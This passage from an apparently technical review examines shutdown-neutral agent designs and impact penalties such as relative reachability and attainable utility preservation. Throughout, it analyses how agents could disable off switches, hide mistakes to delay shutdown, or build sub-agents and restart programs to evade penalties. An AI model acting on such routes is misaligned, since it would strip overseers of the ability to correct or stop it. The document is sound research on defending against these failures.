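Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because training an agent to maximise its average number of coins would teach it to prefer long runs. Thornley's account of choices between lotteries also narrows the objection. Outside the training grids, a neutral agent pursues its goals normally at each length and gives up only what it could have gained by changing the length. It doesn't choose randomly between a good plan and a poor one.

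POST can still reduce performance a lot. In the paperclip example, "resist" could equally mean giving up one paperclip to repair a failing battery. If a dead battery ends the history just as a shutdown does, the numbers are the same, and the neutral agent lets the battery fail. The designer could instead let the history continue after the battery dies, so that only an operator's command ends it. The repair would then improve the agent's score within each length. How much POST reduces performance therefore depends partly on what the designer counts as the end of a history, and experiments so far haven't measured this effect in realistic tasks.

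### Histories that begin with a request

Thorstad's other main objection, which concerns the theorem, is that an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. In Thorstad's version of the model, people can send a shutdown request before the agent decides what to do about the button, and the request can change the decision in two ways.

One is through the agent's beliefs. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 and shutting down 4, but a request leads the agent to believe there is a 1 per cent chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent prefers to shut down. This is consistent with all six premises.

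The other is through the agent's preferences about histories. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes can be indifferent to manipulating the button when nobody has made a request, but dislike it after one. This violates the premise about manipulation, so the theorem no longer applies. A whole-history utility can express this dislike directly, while a per-step reward needs at most one extra bit of memory to record the request, as with the warehouse robot. But an agent that dislikes manipulation only after a request may still disable the button before anyone asks.

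Thornley proposes POST as a third line of defence, for cases in which training produces neither an agent that always does what people want nor one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He doesn't assume that agents will be indifferent to what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment without being so unconcerned that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The theorem doesn't settle how likely such an agent is, so Thorstad is right that the case for needing POST depends on further evidence. This is an objection to POST as a precaution only insofar as POST reduces performance.

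### Planning for an unlikely survival

A commenter on an earlier post by Thornley, also titled *The shutdown problem*, objects that the agent has to take absurd possibilities seriously, such as people not shutting it down after it has behaved terribly. For example, suppose operators have sent a shutdown command that fails one time in a million. The agent can save its work, which is worth 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it survives, or prepare to carry on, which is worth 0 if it shuts down and 5 if it survives. An ordinary agent saves its work. Under the Neutrality+ formula, with utilities for the two lengths on the same scale, preparing to carry on scores 5 and saving the work scores 1. The designer could give long histories less weight, but the weights are fixed, so they can't fall when the command arrives.

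Surviving can also be evidence about the agent's abilities. Thornley changes the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and survives concludes that it is powerful, and expects 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so Neutrality doesn't determine which action to choose. Neutrality+ would rank resisting higher, by 10 to 4.

Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people are willing to let the agent continue. And if surviving is evidence of power, surviving after barely resisting is stronger evidence, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In the paper's example, a token effort raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply is reasonable when resistance takes a lot of effort, but it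 is less reassuring if an agent can block shutdown with a single command.

The same commenter worries about deception that delays shutdown as a side effect. An agent that hides a mistake might do better at every length, and hiding it also makes shutdown less likely. POST gives the agent no reason to avoid this, since the agent isn't giving up anything to change the length.

Sub-agents are a problem for the same reason. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that an agent satisfying POST would create helpers if they were useful enough at each possible length, and that POST alone doesn't guarantee that the helpers accept shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, whereas training a different one would give the agent its own alignment problem. This argument covers helpers as capable as the agent, but not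 a short program that restarts a server whenever it stops, since that program needs no training and has no preferences about length.

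## Translating impact penalties

An agent that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone tries to stop it. An impact penalty is meant to limit that damage without requiring a list of everything worth protecting. One early proposal penalized the agent's effect on the world over a whole run. Most later ones penalize impact at every step so that ordinary learning algorithms can use them, and this change affects what the agent does.

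### Impact over a whole run

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an agent the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is the task utility, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They bound u but not R, so that a large gain on the task can't pay for an enormous impact. Their baseline is the world in which the agent never came on. To make that a real possibility, they suppose that the signal that switches the agent on has a tiny chance of failing.

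They describe the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and call this approach "twenty billion questions". If V is one possible list of values for all the variables, then

R = the maximum over V of |P(V | agent on) − P(V | agent off)|.

This measure isn't a whole-history utility, even though it covers the whole run. Suppose Alice and Bob would each win an election with probability 1/2 if the agent were off. Making Alice win gives R = 1/2, and so does making Bob win, but tossing a fair coin to decide who wins gives R = 0. If R were the expected value of a function of single histories, the coin toss would give the average of the two cases, 1/2. So no such function reproduces R, and neither does any per-step reward. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that R isn't a utility function, and warn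 that an agent with such a goal may try to change it.

In a deterministic environment, a designer can get a whole-history utility by comparing the final state sₙ with the state s′ₙ that the baseline would have reached:

U(h) = u(h) − μ·d(sₙ; s′ₙ),

where d is some measure of how far apart the two states are.

### Two per-step formulas

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge for the deviation at every step. The agent's reward is

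r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where β is the weight on impact. To define d, they write reach(s, x) for the ease of getting from state s to state x. It is the expected value of g^N under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps and g is a discount between 0 and 1. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reach over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

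Suppose a robot can stand in any of four places in a room with two vases, which makes 16 states, and let g = 1, so that only permanent losses count. Breaking one vase makes 8 states unreachable, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking both makes 12 unreachable, a deviation of 0.75. A simpler measure based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state gives 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

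Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return under the i-th auxiliary reward after action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues define

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

If doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 6 and 4, and an action changes them to 3 and 5, the fraction is (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. The fraction counts the gain as well as the loss. Reaching a goal that ends the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction is 1 and a task reward of 1 falls to 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes such a task.

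The agent can learn the auxiliary values while it learns the task, and Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges.

### Three baselines

Both formulas need a state or action to compare with, and researchers have mostly used three:

| Baseline | Comparison | What the reward must remember | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state when the agent started | the starting state | interferes with changes that others cause |
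| Inaction | the state now, had the agent never acted | the starting state and the step number | undoes the agent's own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | the state now, had the agent skipped only its latest action | nothing before that action | misses delayed effects |

The third column assumes that nothing happens at random. If there are chance events, the reward may also need a record or simulation of them.

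Krakovna and colleagues illustrate interference with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. A penalty measured against the starting state therefore gives the agent an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

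### The rescued vase

The inaction baseline fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a belt is about to drop a vase, and a robot earns 5 for taking it off. Had the robot never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation of 1. If the robot keeps it intact for 20 steps at γ = 0.9, the charges add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.78.

A whole-history utility that compares only the final states, without discounting the charge, subtracts 1.

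| After the rescue | One charge at the end | A charge at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps the vase safe | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 8.78 = −3.78 |
| Robot breaks it after one step | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Both forms reward *offsetting*, which means undoing the effect of the task after collecting the reward for it. But the incentive grows from 1 to 7.78 when the penalty is summed over steps. If the effort of breaking the vase subtracted 2 from the robot's score, the single penalty would no longer make the robot break it, but the summed penalty still would.

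Relative reachability with g = 1 avoids the problem here, because the robot could always put the vase back on the belt and so has lost no options. With g below 1, the extra steps needed to reach states with a broken vase count as a loss, so the incentive returns.

### Charging only for changes

One might try to stop the charges piling up by charging for changes in impact. If D is the deviation from the inaction baseline, potential-based shaping charges

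γD(next state) − D(current state)

at each step. These charges cancel as shaping terms always do, leaving a total of γᵀD(s_T) after T steps. At γ = 0.9, a deviation of 1 therefore costs 0.12 in a run of 20 steps and about 0.005 in a run of 50. The robot has almost no reason to break the rescued vase, but it also has almost no reason to avoid breaking any other.

Penalizing each step by D(next state) − D(current state) avoids this, but discounting still shrinks the penalty for late damage. It shrinks late task rewards by the same factor, so the penalty is weakened mainly when the agent gains early from something that does damage late.

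Dividing that difference by γᵗ exactly reproduces the single penalty at the end, along with the robot's incentive of 1 to break the vase. The baseline causes offsetting, so a more accurate translation can't remove it.

### What the stepwise baseline repairs

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to deal with offsetting. The robot receives a one-time penalty of 1 for taking the vase off the belt. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so keeping it safe adds no penalty and breaking it adds another penalty of 1. At γ = 0.9, the robot gets 5 − 1 = 4 for keeping the vase and 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 for breaking it one step later.

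With this repair, the penalty can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would lead to the same broken vase, so no step is penalized for the breakage.

An agent can exploit the same gap to avoid shutdown. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent is switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. They calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch at the first step, because the agent could still disable it at the second. Measuring the penalty against actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

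*Inaction rollouts* extend the comparison into the future. A model simulates several steps of doing nothing, once starting after the action and once starting after doing nothing in its place. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all later moments, giving the moment k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. An irreversible loss k steps after the action therefore receives γᵏ of the full penalty. At γ = 0.9, that fraction is 0.81 for a vase that breaks after two steps and 0.005 for one that breaks after 50.

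Rollouts don't give the agent a reason to undo a delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door avoids no further penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, closing it can even add a second penalty, because saving the vase changes what the agent could achieve. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, since the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

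In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner defended the stepwise baseline as a way to account for how people respond to the agent. But he acknowledged that it treats a person's response the same way as a gust of wind, and said he didn't know how to separate the two.

Doing nothing can also be a poor default. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that an agent compared with that crash wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* adds that rollouts can penalize the agent each time it steers to stay on the road. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose reference is an agent that always delegates to a human. That reference sets a standard of performance but doesn't measure side effects.

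### An agent that builds a sub-agent

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, whatever happens around it. Armstrong shows how to exploit this in a 2020 post, *Appendix*. An agent has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor lined with teleporters. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting, so the penalty discourages the agent from changing its distance from the nearest teleporter. Acting alone, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter.

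If the robot has the parts, it can do better by building a sub-agent, a second robot, beside itself. It stays the same distance from the teleporter while it builds, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, while the sub-agent walks into the teleporter, gains the ability to go anywhere and presses the blue button.

Whether rollouts catch this depends on the auxiliary goals. A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that a rollout includes whatever the sub-agent does while its builder does nothing. The designer could therefore choose auxiliary goals that any active sub-agent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before it was built. According to another reply, rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline from the moment the sub-agent exists. The sub-agent must then avoid pressing the red button, but it can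 still learn to teleport. This replaces a limit on what the agent *could* do with one on what the sub-agent *does*, as in twenty billion questions. Even if building the sub-agent incurs some penalty, that penalty may still be lower than for any other way of doing the task.

The inaction baseline has a similar weakness. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong penalises an agent for being able to reach a red button in fewer than eight moves. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to take a 28-move route to its goal. A sub-agent can reach the goal in nine moves, because the penalty depends only on how quickly the original agent could reach the red button, and that agent hasn't moved. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.39 after nine moves and 0.05 after 28, so building a sub-agent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 moves. The agent has to give up some control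 over the sub-agent, since being able to order it onto the red button would count as the agent's own ability.

Even without a sub-agent, an agent that can make itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. In a fixed environment, R_AUP is an ordinary Markov reward with exponential discounting, so the agent's plans are consistent over time. But the agent may still benefit from restricting its later actions, because the restriction changes the values used to calculate the penalty.

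*Subagents and impact measures* concludes that sub-agents defeat limits on gaining power but not limits on losing it. This weakens attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, because relative reachability is meant to keep options open, while attainable utility preservation was also meant to stop the agent from becoming too powerful.

### The utility that the stepwise penalty adds up to

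Summing R_AUP over a history h = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … gives the whole-history utility

U(h) = Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − Qᵢ(sₜ, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(sₜ, ∅)].

Within one environment, the Qᵢ are fixed numbers, so U depends only on the history and ranks policies exactly as R_AUP does. If the penalty uses rollouts, the rollout values replace the Qᵢ.

This utility adds up the penalties for individual steps rather than comparing two final states. If moving a crate incurs a penalty of 0.4 and moving it back incurs another 0.4, the agent receives both penalties even though the room ends up as it was. A theorem about impact on the final state therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent trained with a stepwise penalty.

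Because the Qᵢ are dynamics-dependent, the same history can have a different utility in another environment.

### Tasks about what could happen

Skalse and Abate define a *modal reward* as a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities τ. One of their examples gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't return to the start.

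They prove two things about such rewards:

- In any single environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies in the same way. To find it, fill in the actual τ and write down the resulting number for each state and action.
- Across all environments with the same states and actions, no single Markov reward does this, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*.

A task is vacuous if a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, so the second result follows directly from the definition. The substantive step is showing that a particular task isn't vacuous. The result doesn't imply that any two given environments need different rewards.

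Two buildings show that the task of staying able to return is not vacuous. In each, a robot can stay outside a storeroom or go in and remain there. The storeroom door opens from the inside in only one of the buildings. Going in earns 0.5, and the robot loses 1 if it can't get out again. Going in is therefore worth 0.5 where the door opens from the inside, which is better than staying out, and −0.5 where it doesn't, which is worse. Each choice produces the same history in both buildings because the robot never tries to leave, so a fixed reward or a fixed whole-history utility gives that choice the same value in both.

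If the state includes the type of door, the two buildings become two cases of one environment, and an ordinary reward is enough. The impossibility therefore depends on which facts the designer puts in the state and which in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory because the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped.

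"On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive ..." sketches an algorithm that learns the best achievable value for each of several side tasks and makes the main reward depend on those values. The paper doesn't test it, but attainable utility preservation, which the paper cites as an example of a modal task, already works in much this way.

### Why attainable utility preservation sometimes allows shutdown

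In Turner's ten-step example, if a fixed reward on the endings made the agent strictly accept every correction, it also gave the agent a reason to provoke one. A dynamics-dependent reward can avoid this because its values change with what would happen by default.

Suppose the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals is 1 while it is running and 0 once it is off. The agent receives a task reward of 0.5 for continuing, and the unscaled penalty is 1 per unit of change in ability.

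| If the agent does nothing | Action | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is shut down | accepts shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is shut down | disables the switch | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| It keeps running | carries on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It keeps running | shuts itself down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The agent accepts shutdown when it is coming anyway and doesn't seek it otherwise. This requires a penalty on gains in ability as well as losses, since disabling the switch raises the agent's ability from 0 to 1. The comparison must also include the shutdown. If shutdown is due at step 30 and the rollouts cover only the next nine steps, the agent is still running in both simulations and disabling the switch may incur no penalty. There may also be no penalty if the operators would press the button only after seeing the agent misbehave, because they wouldn't press it if the agent did nothing.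 If carrying on earned 2 instead of 0.5, the agent would disable the switch despite the penalty.

### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five small grids. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect being tested. By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

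| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase intact | Doesn't block a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full method (stepwise, rollouts) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
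| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Charges only for losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

In this test, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five with their design choices, so the comparison is more informative about baselines than about reachability. In the crate test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. On AXRP, Turner said later work in larger environments needed only one.

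Krakovna and colleagues ran their own comparison, scaled so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, with 20 runs for each setting:

- *Sushi*: an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two.
- *Vase*: an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounting, relative reachability scored 0, because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. All penalties with the stepwise baseline did well.
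- *Box*: an agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did the measure that asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1 with every baseline.

In each case, Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which was hidden from the agent. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The results therefore show that a good weight existed in each grid, but a designer without that measure would need another way to find it.

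### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for how well it could do an unknown next task, where each task is to reach some goal state:

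β · D(s) · (average over goals i of γ^Nᵢ(s)).

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps to goal i, and the formula uses the expected value of γ^Nᵢ(s) if that number is uncertain. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

The factor D makes this a good translation of a judgement about the end of a run. If γ is the chance that the current task continues for another step, the discounted rewards add up to the expected value of the agent's options when the task stops. For the vase that stays intact for 20 steps, the same weights turn a deviation of 1 into penalties totalling 0.88 before the end and 0.12 at the end, which add up to 1 instead of 8.78.

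Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. The agent might take food from a person who is eating, because some future task could involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues define an *interference incentive* as any case in which, with no task reward, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the default policy does. To remove it, they imagine a reference agent that has followed the default from the start, and reward a future task only once both agents could have finished it. In a deterministic environment, γ^Nᵢ(s) becomes

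γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)),

where s′ is the reference agent's state. They prove that no policy then beats the default in a deterministic environment, and that the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. In their gridworlds, the version with a baseline avoided both side effects and interference, while the version without one interfered.

The default runs from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door in the shop example but can also bring back offsetting. Suppose one possible future goal involves the broken vase, and the reference agent could reach it in two steps. An agent that has rescued the vase needs five, so at γ = 0.9 the goal contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 to its average. Breaking the vase could raise this to 0.9² = 0.81. Goals that need an intact vase contribute nothing either way, since the reference agent can't reach them.

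### Recent penalties and the choice of weight

Recent methods keep the stepwise comparison but change what they compare. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes only negative changes in a set of imagined values. In tests by Turner and colleagues, penalizing only losses made an agent disable its off switch, so this choice needs checking wherever shutdown matters. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the action's harm rate from the outcome at each step and sums the discounted results. The harm rate is measured against a reference action, which can be fixed in advance or come from a baseline policy.

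All of these methods need a weight on the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very high weight μ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but warned that one step might take it straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. Turner worried on AXRP that competing firms would each allow their agents a little more impact than is safe.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight while the agent is running. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and charges for the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. After each step, the weight changes by

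η(loss − α),

where η is a step size, the loss is between 0 and 1, and α is the acceptable average loss. With α = 0.05, one harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Since the weight depends on past losses, the penalty is Markov only if the state includes the current weight.

The method keeps the long-run average loss at or below α if the default action is safe and a high enough weight makes the agent choose it. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rates of harmful actions closely matched the chosen targets. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it permits an occasional irreversible action unless the loss from that action would push the average above α.
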